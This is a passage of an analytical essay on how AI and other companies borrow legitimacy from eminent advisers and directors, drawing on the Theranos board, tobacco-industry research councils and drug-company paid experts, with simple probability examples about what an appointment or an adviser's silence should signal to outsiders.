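# Eminent endorsers and advisers as a source of legitimacy for AI companies

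## What does a company gain from an eminent name?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies appoint Nobel laureates, former ministers and central bankers, doctors and well-known safety researchers as advisers, trustees and directors. These people act as endorsers because their names make a company or its claims more credible, even if they never speak in its favour. The companies hope to gain legitimacy, meaning the belief among customers, investors, officials and their own staff that their conduct is proper and deserves trust. The practice is much older than AI. Cigarette makers recruited scientists, drug makers pay physicians, and start-ups with little to sell have filled their boards with famous people.

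Theranos, a blood-testing start-up in Palo Alto, California, filled its board with eminent names. Its collapse led to lawsuits and criminal trials in which directors and investors testified about what they had known and whom they had trusted. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and claimed that it could run fast, accurate tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. In July 2011 she got an introduction to George Shultz, a former US secretary of state. *A singular board at Theranos* (Parloff, 2014) reports that their appointment was scheduled for ten minutes but lasted two and a half hours, and that Shultz, struck by what he called her "purity of motivation", joined the board that month. Nearly all the other outside directors came to the company through him. They included the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry, the former senators Sam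 Nunn and Bill Frist, the admiral Gary Roughead and the Marine general James Mattis. Parloff thought the board might be the most illustrious in American corporate history for public service.

Hardly any of Theranos's directors could judge a blood test. Reingold (2015), in *Theranos' board*, reviewed all twelve on the day in October 2015 when the *Wall Street Journal* questioned the reliability of the company's tests. Two ran the company: Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani. Frist, a surgeon, was the only one with a current medical licence, and the epidemiologist William Foege had retired. Six had no medical or technological experience, and their average age was 80. Reingold concluded that the company had chosen its directors for their connections in government. A company spokesperson pointed to Foege, Frist and a separate medical advisory board. In *USA v. Holmes*, which upheld Holmes's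 convictions for defrauding investors, the appeals judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) wrote that Theranos's own device ran only twelve kinds of test on patients' blood. The company ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines.

Theranos's eminent directors still helped it raise money. Daniel Mosley, a New York lawyer, had Kissinger as a client for most of two decades. Iyengar's *What we learned this week in the trial of Elizabeth Holmes* reports that Kissinger described Theranos to Mosley as a "terrific company" and asked for his opinion of it. Mosley invested $6 million of his own and introduced Holmes to several very rich families. His clients and acquaintances invested $403 million, including $150 million from the Waltons, the family behind Walmart. The SEC, the American markets regulator, put the total raised at more than $700 million in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani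 Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), so a conversation between one director and his lawyer helped bring in roughly half of it.

It is harder to say how much of that money the name itself drew, because Mosley testified that he had also relied on *Fortune*'s admiring cover story of 2014 and on a favourable report with Pfizer's logo on it. Pfizer had not written the report, and Holmes admitted that she had put the logos of several drug companies on such documents herself. Nguyen wrote that investors found it significant that large independent firms were vouching for the technology. At least one director was also misled. KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial* reports that Mattis admitted he had no background in laboratory testing and said the drug companies' supposed validation had reassured him, because it showed "it wasn't just Elizabeth talking about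 it".

### Legitimacy and signals

The standard account of legitimacy in the study of organisations is Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). It defines legitimacy as a general perception that what an organisation does is desirable or proper by the norms of the society around it. People may accept an organisation because it serves their interests (pragmatic legitimacy), because they approve of it morally (moral legitimacy), or because it makes sense to them and they take it for granted (cognitive legitimacy). A retired general on a board can supply all three, even among people who don't know whether the company's product works. An army buyer may expect the product to be useful, a citizen may admire the general's service, and an investor who has seen many boards may find that this one looks the way a serious company's board should.

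Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* offers a reason why a sensible outsider might give weight to a name, though it is about hiring. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is. If a degree takes able people less effort than it takes others, able applicants will find it worth getting and the rest will not. The employer can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. A signal of this kind works because it is harder to acquire for people who lack the quality in question.

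An expert's reputation might work in the same way. Experts who spent decades earning a reputation could lose it by joining a company that turns out badly, so they should be more willing to join sound companies than unsound ones. But a company can pay experts for taking that risk, whereas students bear the cost of their own degrees. If enough money or flattery overcomes an expert's reluctance, the decision to join is no longer evidence that the company is sound. Mattis received $150,000 a year and 500,000 stock options from Theranos. He had also invested $84,000 of his own so as to "have skin in the game", which gave him reason to examine the company closely but also to hope he would find nothing wrong.

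The form of the appointment matters too, because it determines what the endorser can see and decide. A public supporter praises the company from outside and may know only what is public. A paid consultant answers the questions the company chooses to ask. Members of an advisory council give advice that the company may ignore. From here on, "adviser" means anyone appointed on those terms. Directors vote on the company's affairs and can dismiss its chief executive, and trustees may hold a right such as electing the directors. These are examples of formal power, a legal right to make decisions that the company must accept. An outside reviewer examines one product or result and reports on it.

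Theranos went through most of this list. It began with eminent directors, who had less formal power than they appeared to, because Holmes held a majority of the shareholders' votes, which normally lets a shareholder replace the board. After the *Journal*'s exposé, the company cut the board to five and, as Fortune (2015) reported, moved Kissinger, Shultz and others to an advisory board of counselors, where they were still associated with the company but no longer had board votes. According to BioPharma Dive, it only later added laboratory experts to its medical advisory board and let them review its devices and data.

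### What prestige is worth to a young firm

Theranos is one company, and a fraudulent one. The usual reference on what affiliations are worth to ordinary start-ups is a 1999 paper by Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels, which Chicago Booth, where Stuart taught, summarised in *Building a Name*. They studied 301 young, venture-backed biotechnology firms, recording their alliances and private financing and collecting information on more than 30,000 patents. They measured how quickly each firm went from incorporation to its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, and how highly the market valued it at that point. Firms with prominent business partners went public sooner and at higher valuations than comparable firms without them.

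The advantage was greatest when outsiders had the least other information about a company. Two firms in the sample had partners of similar standing that held stakes in them, Monsanto in Invitron and American Cyanamid in Cytogen. Invitron went public before it was three years old, and Cytogen at six. From the pattern across the whole sample, Stuart and his co-authors estimated that the partner added 91% to Invitron's market value and less than 1% to Cytogen's. These are a statistical model's predictions for two firms, so the exact figures are less reliable than the gap between them.

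This result is hard to apply to eminent individuals. Monsanto could send its own scientists to inspect Invitron before it invested, and a large partner brings a sales force and experience with regulators as well as a name. Some of the 91% may therefore reflect help that Invitron received, or quality that Monsanto detected but the patent records did not show. A former secretary of state can offer a blood-testing firm little such help and has little ability to judge its technology.

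In this research, a company's age stands for a record that outsiders can examine. Theranos was ten years old when it raised money in late 2013, but it had shown investors very little. Chris Lucas, whose fund had backed it since 2006, testified that it never gave him the detailed financial statements he was used to getting. He relied on the judgement of his uncle, a former chairman of its board. A company that keeps its record private can continue to get the benefit that Stuart and his co-authors found for very young companies.

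Firms also seem to buy prestige when they most need it. *Puttin' on the Ritz* (Chen, Hambrick and Pollock, 2008) offers two explanations for the hiring of prestigious people in the year before an IPO. Companies that already have prestige may attract more of it ("snowballing"), or companies that lack it may hurry to acquire some before investors start looking ("dressing up"). Among the 242 software companies studied, snowballing explained a substantial part of the hiring, but there was also strong evidence of dressing up. As the IPO approached, firms short of prestige hired well-known executives and directors aggressively and paid more for them. A firm that lacks prestige isn't necessarily a bad one, but an outsider who sees a celebrated director arrive just before a share sale has reason to ask how much the company paid and how long it had lacked such a director.

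Pollock, Chen and colleagues (2010) argued in *How much prestige is enough?* that prestigious executives, directors, venture capital firms and underwriters each give investors a different signal of a young firm's worth. An underwriter risks its own money and future business in the sale, while a director may have only a fee at stake.

### What an outsider can infer when an expert joins

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider gives a company a 50% chance of being responsible, and that an expert of a certain kind, when asked, joins responsible companies 60% of the time and irresponsible ones 20% of the time. If 200 companies, half of them responsible, each ask such an expert to join, 60 responsible companies and 20 irresponsible ones will succeed. Since 60 of the 80 companies with an expert are responsible, news that the expert has joined should raise the outsider's estimate from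 50% to 75%.

If irresponsible companies offer more money or flattery until experts join them 60% of the time too, 60 of the 120 companies with an expert are responsible, and the estimate stays at 50%. The appointment is then worthless as evidence, even though the expert is as honest and distinguished as before. If irresponsible companies want the name so badly that they outbid the others, and experts join them 60% of the time and responsible companies only 40%, the appointment should lower the estimate to 40%. The dressing-up that Chen and his co-authors found gives a reason to take this possibility seriously.

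When joining does carry information, so does declining. With the original rates of 60% and 20%, experts turn down 40 responsible companies and 80 irresponsible ones, so a known refusal should lower the outsider's estimate of the chance that the company is responsible to about 33%. But refusals rarely become known, and companies have no reason to announce them.

Shultz's career illustrates the point about rates. The drug maker Gilead (2005) announced his retirement from its board after about ten years. Its directors in 1998 also included the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, as chairman, and Gordon Moore of Intel, and Gilead (1998) announced that the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Berg was joining them. Chicago Booth cited Gilead as a firm that had gained attention through its directors' visibility. Gilead went on to develop important antiviral drugs. An investor who had learned from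 Gilead that Shultz's name marked a sound company would have been misled when he joined the board of Theranos in 2011. Two companies cannot establish a rate, but an outsider should expect to see the same name on a success and a fraud if the rates are close.

A long list of names adds less than it seems to. If three experts each investigate a company independently, and each is three times as likely to join a responsible one, the odds that the company is responsible rise from 1:1 to 27:1, or about 96%. If the second and third join because they trust the first, the odds rise only to 3:1, or 75%. Nearly all of Theranos's outside directors came through Shultz, so their number was mostly evidence of how many people he knew.

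### What an outsider can infer from silence

Most endorsers say little after they join, and outsiders tend to take the silence as a good sign because they assume such a person would speak up if something were wrong. How much the silence should reassure them depends on the chance *a* that the adviser learns of any misconduct and the chance *s* that the adviser then speaks out. An irresponsible company escapes public criticism from its adviser with probability 1 − *a* × *s*. If advisers never raise false alarms, a responsible company always escapes it. An outsider who again starts from 50% and hears nothing should then put the chance that the company is responsible at 1 / (2 − *a* × *s*).

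Deterrence depends on the same two chances. Let *G* be what the company stands to gain from misconduct and *L* what it would lose if the adviser exposed it. The probability of exposure is *a* × *s*, so the prospect of exposure deters the company only if *a* × *s* × *L* is greater than *G*.

| *a* (learns of it) | *s* (speaks out) | Belief after silence | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | about 74% | more than 1.6 × *G* |
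| 0.8 | 0.2 | about 54% | more than 6.25 × *G* |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | about 51% | more than 25 × *G* |

The chance that an adviser sees something is multiplied by the chance that they would talk about it, so a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other. For an outsider, an adviser who sees nearly everything but would hardly ever talk is little better than one who sees almost nothing.

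At Theranos both were low, even though information was available. Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at the company, found that it ran its quality checks on commercial machines, resigned, and took his concerns to his grandfather. "He didn't believe me," Tyler recalled in NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022). The elder Shultz answered that Holmes had assured him the company exceeded every regulatory standard. A warning counts as learning, in the sense of *a*, only if the recipient believes it, and Shultz weighed his grandson's word against that of a founder he had been seeing every week. Bloomberg (2017) reported that when Shultz was asked under oath about the use of other firms' machines, he said, "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me." Roughead had known that Theranos sometimes used them. Press reports later showed him how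 extensive the practice was, but he still did not ask Holmes about it.

One director, the former Wells Fargo chief Dick Kovacevich, wrote to ask whether the tests ran on the company's device. Holmes replied that Theranos was moving from one regulatory "framework" to another. An earlier director, Avie Tevanian, who had worked for Steve Jobs, was troubled by much of what he saw. He told Good Morning America that Holmes began to ignore him and then had another director ask him to resign, which he did. If a founder can remove directors this way, the remaining directors' silence is weaker evidence that the company is sound, because the directors most likely to notice trouble are gone.

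The inequality assumes that only the adviser might talk, but at Theranos employees gave the evidence to the press and regulators, and the directors added nothing to the risk that Holmes already ran. A famous adviser also increases both *L* and *G*. *L* rises because a denunciation from Kissinger would have done more damage than one from a laboratory technician, and *G* rises because a company with Kissinger on its board can raise more money on a false claim. Unless *a* and *s* are high enough, a famous adviser can make misconduct more tempting.

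### Constraining and laundering

Here, an endorser "constrains" a company by making it act differently from how it would otherwise have acted, whether through argument, a vote or the company's fear of what the endorser might say in public. An endorser "launders" a company by giving it more credibility than the endorser's knowledge of it and influence over it justify. Laundering in this sense doesn't require bad faith, unlike the "ethics washing" of which critics accuse AI firms. Mattis believed what Holmes told him, and so, for years, did Shultz, who gave Theranos much of its credibility.

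The calculation about silence can be used to measure laundering. Suppose an adviser's real values of *a* and *s* are both 0.2, but the public, seeing a distinguished and apparently fearless person, takes them to be 0.8. Outsiders will put the chance that the company is responsible at 74% when the evidence supports 51%. The company gains 23 points of unearned credit because outsiders can see the adviser's reputation but not the contract, the meeting papers or the questions that went unanswered.

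The same appointment can also constrain the company. Suppose that, if exposed, the company would lose thirty times what it gains by hiding a dangerous defect, or ten times what it gains by exaggerating a test result. If the chances *a* and *s* are both 0.2, the expected loss is 1.2 times the gain for hiding the defect and 0.4 times the gain for exaggerating the result. The adviser's presence therefore deters the company from hiding the defect but not from exaggerating the result. Outsiders who think both chances are 0.8 will believe the exaggerated result, because they will expect the adviser to deter exaggeration too.

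## What did the tobacco industry's scientific advisers do for it?

Theranos's directors could not judge its blood tests, but the scientists who advised America's cigarette makers from the 1950s to the 1990s included well-known cancer researchers, who were as able as anyone to see that smoking caused lung cancer. What their names did for the industry therefore depended on whether they would say so openly. Whistle-blowers and lawsuits have since made public millions of pages of the companies' internal papers, so we can compare what the advisers thought they were doing with what the companies wanted from them.

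### The Frank Statement and the advisory board

In 1953 Ernst Wynder, a researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, reported that he had produced tumours in mice by painting their backs with condensed cigarette smoke. Tobacco companies replied on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. They disputed the studies linking smoking to lung cancer and promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They said a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would direct the research, with advice from a board of distinguished scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business.

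The companies had hired John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced their chief executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. His firm ran the Committee for its first few years. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a 1996 investigation by Jon Cohen in Science, quotes a 1954 memo from the firm. Hill's staff wrote that the purpose at that stage should be "reassurance of the public", and that people should know of "weighty scientific views" that there was no proof against cigarettes.

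The Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, chose Clarence Cook Little as its first scientific director. Little was a geneticist and cancer researcher who had been president of the universities of Maine and Michigan. The Committee hired Robert Hockett as his deputy. Hockett had been the first scientific director of a foundation that sugar companies set up to fund research favourable to them, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. Little worked with a Scientific Advisory Board of respected researchers from universities and hospitals.

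The grants worked much as government grants do. Scientists applied, the board judged their proposals, and those who won grants published their results without asking the companies' permission. Five tobacco companies supplied most of the money in proportion to their revenues. By 1994 the Council had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers, including $19.5 million that year. Most of this research had little obvious connection with smoking. The board paid for studies of cancer genes, cell receptors, gene regulation and immunology.

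Meanwhile the companies told the public that scientists were still looking for the answer, though other scientists thought they had found it. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes a 1957 study group, with members from the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute, which concluded that the evidence established smoking as a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". In 1959 a group of leading epidemiologists and statisticians, including Wynder, agreed that there was more to learn but said that science had never required people to wait for all the evidence before judging what they already had.

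The companies could answer this by pointing to the Council, and they were still doing so decades later. In 1990 fifth-graders at a New York school wrote to the RJ Reynolds Tobacco Company about the dangers of smoking. The company told their principal that the industry had set up the Council in a sincere attempt to find out what harm, if any, smoking did, and that scientists still did not know what caused the diseases reported to be associated with smoking.

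The names were useful in Congress too. At a hearing in 1994, James Glenn, a urologist and former medical school dean who was then the Council's president, testified that nobody had shown that smoking in itself caused any disease. He added that three of the Council's grantees had gone on to win Nobel prizes: Harold Varmus, by then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Stanley Cohen and Baruj Benacerraf. Neither Varmus nor Benacerraf had spoken in favour of cigarettes. Varmus told Science that he had taken the money in the 1980s because his laboratory was deeply in debt, and that even then he had not wanted the industry "laying claim to me". Benacerraf said the Council had supported members of his department and that there was no evidence it had ever paid him.

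A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston reported in 1994 that cigarette makers had also named the Council's board members, its grantees and their institutions when defending themselves against wrongful-death suits. The committee accepted that the Council had not interfered directly with anyone's research, but concluded that the Council had exploited the researchers' reputations for the industry's commercial benefit. The hospital barred its staff from taking the Council's money.

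### What the advisers said in their defence

Board members who spoke to Cohen said they had chosen the grants freely. Manfred Karnovsky, a retired Harvard biochemist, said there had been no undue pressure in his ten years on the board. The cancer virologist Peter Vogt, of the Scripps Research Institute, thought the board as "clean" as any review panel at the NIH. Raymond Erikson, another Harvard biologist, said many members felt they were helping young investigators, who often struggled to win federal grants. Only a few past and present members returned Cohen's calls, and Vogt had himself received Council money to study cancer genes. But many grantees agreed that the industry had left them alone.

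The scientists' trust in one another also helped the Council. Inder Verma, a gene-therapy researcher at the Salk Institute, applied for a grant because he respected the people on the board and "didn't have big questions". The virologist Ronald Luftig knew a very good scientist on the board and felt that he was taking money from that scientist, not from an unscrupulous company. Shultz's friends joined the Theranos board in much the same way. Each new grantee gave the Council another respectable name to mention to later applicants or to Congress.

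Sydney Brenner, one of the founders of molecular biology, went furthest in defending the money. In 1995 he set up a research institute in California with a promise from Philip Morris of $15 million a year for 15 years. The total of $225 million was nearly as much as the Council had given out in four decades. Brenner had emphysema, which he thought tobacco had almost certainly caused. He called the money a gift whose only condition was to do good work.

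This defence is largely convincing for the ordinary grants. The board seems to have picked good proposals, and the scientists did useful work that might otherwise have gone unfunded. But peer review only establishes that a proposal is a good way to answer its own question. The board could fund excellent work on gene regulation for forty years without telling smokers anything about cigarettes, and each paper made the Council look more like a scientific body.

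Even when a grantee did study smoking, the Council could play down the result. Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist at Kaiser Permanente in California, used a Council grant to show that smokers had higher rates of heart disease than non-smokers. He published the finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979. The Council issued a press release saying that he had not suggested cause and effect, and that smoking "may or may not be hazardous". The board's independence extended to the choice of grants but not to the Council's press statements.

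### The projects that lawyers chose

The board did not review all of the Council's research. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how the industry's lawyers took direct responsibility for many of the Council's funding decisions from 1966 onwards. Records sent to Congress list 139 of these "special projects" up to 1991, costing about $18 million. That equals about 7% of what the Council gave out in its first forty years, but the projects served a different purpose from the ordinary grants.

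Much of the evidence comes from internal papers of the Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation, which an anonymous source sent to researchers in the 1990s. Ernest Pepples, the company's general counsel, wrote to its chairman in 1978 that the Council had begun as a public relations effort. He added that one aim of the special projects was to recruit researchers and physicians who could testify for the industry in court or before legislators. Some projects drew attention away from tobacco by studying other possible causes of illness, such as genes, stress and diet.

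Having lawyers run this work also helped the companies keep it secret. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and companies claimed it for documents about the special projects. In 1992 H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge who had read some of these documents for a smoker's lawsuit, noted that the ordinary grants were generally unrelated to the main health questions, while the special projects bore directly on them. He concluded that the industry had abused the privilege. An appeals court removed Sarokin from the case because his language gave an appearance of bias, but another judge reached the same conclusion about the privilege in 2006.

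Glenn did not deny that companies had chosen these projects. He told Congress that the Council had only passed on money for work its sponsors thought worthwhile. The recipients may not have known about the companies' role. Theodor Sterling, an epidemiologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, received $5.8 million, almost a third of the total, and published work arguing that health officials greatly overestimated deaths from tobacco. He told Cohen that until recently he'd had "no idea" that lawyers were involved.

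Bero also co-wrote *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of the Brown & Williamson papers, which concluded that scientific merit had played little role in the choice of outside projects. That is hard to reconcile with what Karnovsky and Vogt said. The study drew heavily on memoranda between lawyers, so it is probably a better guide to the projects that lawyers handled than to the board's own meetings. If so, both accounts can be true, and the respectable grants made the others look legitimate. An outsider who heard that the Council had an eminent board had no reason to suspect that it spent some of its money without the board's review.

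When second-hand smoke became the issue, three tobacco companies founded another such body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988. A science advisory board reviewed most of its projects, and tobacco executives chose the rest. Bero reports that between 1989 and 1993 the Center spent $11.2 million on the reviewed projects and $4 million on those the executives chose. Of the reviewed projects, 70% dealt with pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the executives' projects concerned second-hand smoke. Six of the Center's researchers testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position.

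### What the advisers believed

Kenneth Warner, a health economist at the University of Michigan, noticed that the Council's board had never publicly contradicted the companies, which still maintained that nobody had proved that smoking caused disease. He therefore asked all 13 members whether they believed smoking was a cause of lung cancer. In *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* (Warner, 1991), he reports that only four replied, despite repeated opportunities, and that all four said yes. Two others had already said so in their professional publications, which left seven with no view on record.

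The members who didn't answer the poll may have ignored it because Warner was a critic of the industry, or because the board's job was to assess grants, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought. A survey of the Council's grantees, published in the same issue of the *American Journal of Public Health*, is better evidence of their likely views. *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) found that the vast majority thought smoking was an addiction that caused a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93% of those surveyed strongly believed that smoking caused most lung-cancer deaths. If the board thought as its grantees did, about 12 of its 13 members held that view.

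The industry answered that it sponsored studies without regard to their results. This is a fair defence of the grants, but it makes the companies' public position harder to justify, because they cited their support for these scientists as proof that they wanted the truth while disregarding what nearly all of them had concluded. Cummings and his co-authors interpreted the result the same way, and they urged scientists to consider the ethics of accepting the money.

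An example with invented numbers shows how much a silent board could mislead a smoker. Suppose she is 80% sure that scientists have settled the question against cigarettes. She also assumes that, if they have, there is an 80% chance that a board of eminent researchers would protest at its sponsors' denials. If the question is still open, the board has nothing to protest. In 100 situations like this, the question is settled in 80, and the board stays silent in 16 of those. It is also silent in the 20 where the question is open. If she hears no protest, her confidence that the question is settled should fall to 44% (16 out of 36).

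If the true chance of a protest were only 5%, the board would be silent in 76 of the 80 settled cases, and her estimate should have fallen only from 80% to 79%. It fell further because she overestimates how readily the scientists would speak, and the companies benefit from that error. She will be misled even if every scientist is honest and privately agrees with the Surgeon General. Their opinions would have helped her only if they had published them as a board, where she might have heard of them.

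Warner reports that members of a similar body advising the Australian industry had strongly and publicly opposed the claim that smoking was not an established cause of disease, and he hoped that the Americans would do the same. A cigarette maker's scientific advisers could evidently contradict the company in public.

### Ernst Wynder and Philip Morris

Wynder had contradicted the industry for years before it began to pay for his work. In 1950, he and the surgeon Evarts Graham published one of the first large studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Philip Morris first approached him in 1955 for advice on repeating his mouse experiments. He told its representative that he was in favour of "improved tobacco" and did not consider himself an opponent of it.

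In 1961 Philip Morris began giving $25,000 a year to Sloan-Kettering, where Wynder worked. The institute's director, Frank Horsfall, publicly doubted that smoking caused cancer. In 1962 he and other officials began to vet Wynder more strictly before he could speak in the institute's name. An internal Philip Morris report in 1964 described the "proper and pleasing effect" of this and recommended that the donations continue. The papers do not establish that the money caused the vetting. Peyton Rous, a Nobel laureate on the institute's board, intervened to stop others from suppressing Wynder's studies, which might otherwise have fared worse.

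Wynder later left and founded the American Health Foundation, which aimed among other things to develop a less harmful cigarette. Philip Morris lent the foundation equipment, paid for its scientists' advice and gave it at least $5.7 million between 1973 and 1995. Ruder & Finn, a public relations firm that also worked for Philip Morris, handled the foundation's publicity. When the foundation opened a new research building, the firm assured Philip Morris that the press kit contained "not one single mention of the problem of smoking and health".

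Wynder became most useful to Philip Morris on second-hand smoke. He thought the evidence that it caused lung cancer was weak. At an industry conference in Vienna in 1984, he and a colleague issued a press release saying that research had not proved the danger, and the company marked it for the widest possible distribution. A German industry official remarked that without Wynder, nobody would have taken the position that passive smoking was not really a problem.

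Wynder probably meant what he said. His own data supported him, and in 1986 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll, another pioneer of research on smoking and cancer, also thought the risk to an individual non-smoker was generally very small. In 1993 researchers at Wynder's foundation found that non-smokers exposed to cigarette smoke absorbed a lung carcinogen from it, and he changed his mind. Philip Morris's support began to shrink at about the same time. The company had not needed to buy his opinion, because it could fund him while he held it and spend less once he no longer did.

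Wynder's opinion was more persuasive because he had been one of the tobacco industry's earliest critics. Smokers would expect a cigarette company's own scientist to call second-hand smoke harmless, but they could reasonably take notice when a critic said the danger was unproven. But a critic's opinion deserves that extra trust only if outsiders know who is paying him. Wynder regularly thanked the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute in his papers, and researchers who later searched them found none that acknowledged Philip Morris's funding.

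A 1987 paper on dietary fat and lung cancer is much harder to defend. A Philip Morris employee did the original work. Hugh Cullman, a senior executive, told the chief executive that it had gone to Wynder "as we have no credibility". Wynder rewrote it and published it with colleagues in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*. Readers were not told where it came from. Wynder's changes disappointed the company, so he had not simply signed what it sent him, but he had lent his name to an argument that Philip Morris chose because it drew attention away from cigarettes.

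In return, Wynder wanted a less harmful cigarette. Tobacco companies were interested in one for some years, but their interest was fading by the late 1970s. The difficulty, an official at British American Tobacco explained, was that developing a "safe" cigarette implied that the ones already on sale were unsafe. In 1997 Wynder wrote that scientists who had accepted tobacco money "were muted", but he did not mention that he had accepted it too.

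Wynder at least took his positions independently. Bero contrasts the research the industry sponsored openly with the case of Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor with long-standing secret ties to the industry, whom Philip Morris hired to coordinate its research laboratory in Germany. A University of Geneva inquiry found in 2004 that he had acted as the industry's sponsored agent when he testified as an expert and organised scientific conferences, and that he took no initiative on second-hand smoke without first consulting his industry contacts extensively.

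### The racketeering judgment of 2006

In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers, the Council and the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, under a law against racketeering. In August 2006, after a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the defendants had taken part in a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public".

Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that the Council was part of the "Enterprise", the racketeering law's term for the organisation through which the defendants carried out their scheme. She found that the companies began their joint campaign of denial in the 1950s although they acknowledged the link between smoking and disease in internal documents. She also held that scientists had reached a consensus by 1964, when the Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer. So for the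 rest of the Council's existence, the companies were citing its research as a reason to doubt that consensus.

In the introduction to her opinion, which Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) reproduces, Kessler singled out the lawyers. She wrote that they had told scientists what research they should and should not do, and that they had found "friendly" witnesses, supported them with grants from the industry's research bodies, paid them enormous fees and often hidden the connection. The government had not sued any of the scientists. None of this contradicts Karnovsky's account of his ten years on the board.

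The Council no longer existed. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that a 1998 settlement between the companies and American states had ordered that it and the Center for Indoor Air Research be dissolved. Kessler's judgment then barred American tobacco companies from re-creating either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that an appeals court upheld the judgment in part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The companies also had to publish corrections about the health effects of smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict* reports that they had to start displaying these in about 200,000 shops in the summer of 2023, 69 years after the Frank Statement.

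## How do drug companies use paid medical experts, and what does the payment change?

Drug companies pay medical experts to speak, mostly to other doctors, whereas cigarette makers benefited from scientific advisers who kept quiet about smoking. The drug industry calls these experts key opinion leaders, or KOLs. They are physicians or researchers, usually paid, whose views other doctors follow when deciding what patients take. Doctors are trained to judge medical evidence, so a respected name should sway them less than it swayed Theranos's investors, most of whom lacked that training. Drug companies have measured whether KOLs influence other doctors, and they continue to pay them.

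### How companies choose and train their experts

Drug companies took the idea of "opinion leaders" from sociology. Paul Lazarsfeld of Columbia University studied the 1940 American presidential election and coined the term for people with unusual influence over their acquaintances. In the 1950s Pfizer paid for a study by his student Elihu Katz and others of how doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline. Sergio Sismondo, who studies the drug industry, tells the story in *Possession*, a chapter of his book *Ghost-Managed Medicine*. The researchers advised Pfizer to use opinion leaders systematically, and the company valued this advice so much that it paid them not to publish the results in medical journals. A later reanalysis found that their data did not show local opinion leaders influencing doctors. But companies have since created the conditions for such influence by paying for the lectures,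 dinners and courses where doctors hear one another speak.

Sismondo describes two groups of experts. Companies hire practising physicians to give prepared talks in their own regions, while researchers advise on trials, sit on advisory boards and put their names to papers. Sales representatives usually nominate the physicians, often from among their own customers. Companies can use specialist firms to find researchers by counting citations and mapping professional networks. Some people move from the first group to the second, and the companies give them platforms and contacts along the way.

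The psychiatrist Daniel Carlat has described how Wyeth recruited him in 2001 to give talks about its antidepressant Effexor. The company offered him a training weekend in a Manhattan hotel, then $500 for each hour-long lunchtime talk, or $750 if he had to drive an hour. Physicians who give such talks generally may not change the company's slides, whose wording its lawyers have approved, and they learn scripted answers to common questions. These rules, which exist partly because American regulators treat the talks as promotion, prevent doctors from using the judgement they were hired for in front of the audience.

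Audiences still respond to paid experts. A study by the drug maker Merck, cited by Sismondo, found that meetings led by opinion leaders returned almost twice as much on the company's investment as meetings led by sales representatives. Kimberly Elliott, a sales representative for almost two decades, explained to Moynihan (2008), in *Key opinion leaders*, that many physicians did not believe her but believed a respected doctor who told them the same thing. She paid such doctors $2,500 a lecture and tracked prescriptions before and after. If a speaker made too little difference, the company did not invite them back.

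Moynihan also found a marketing guide that advised companies to look for sympathetic doctors "further down the influence ladder" and raise their profile until they became opinion leaders. This weakens the argument that experts protect their reputations by avoiding bad products, because a doctor who became prominent through a company's conferences may lose more by criticising its drug than by continuing to praise it.

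Most of these doctors seem to believe what they say. In *'You're Not Just a Paid Monkey Reading Slides'*, Sismondo reports that they justify the work by saying that their talks educate other doctors and benefit patients. Companies that can choose from thousands of doctors can find enough who already admire the drug, and an audience that hears only those doctors will overestimate how widely the profession shares their view.

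### Gabapentin

A whistle-blower's lawsuit made it possible to examine one marketing campaign. In December 1993 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, approved gabapentin as an add-on treatment for adults with certain epileptic seizures. Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, sold it as Neurontin. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use, but its maker may not promote it for them. David Franklin, a biologist whom Parke-Davis hired in 1996, left after a few months and sued on the government's behalf, alleging that the company was promoting Neurontin for off-label uses.

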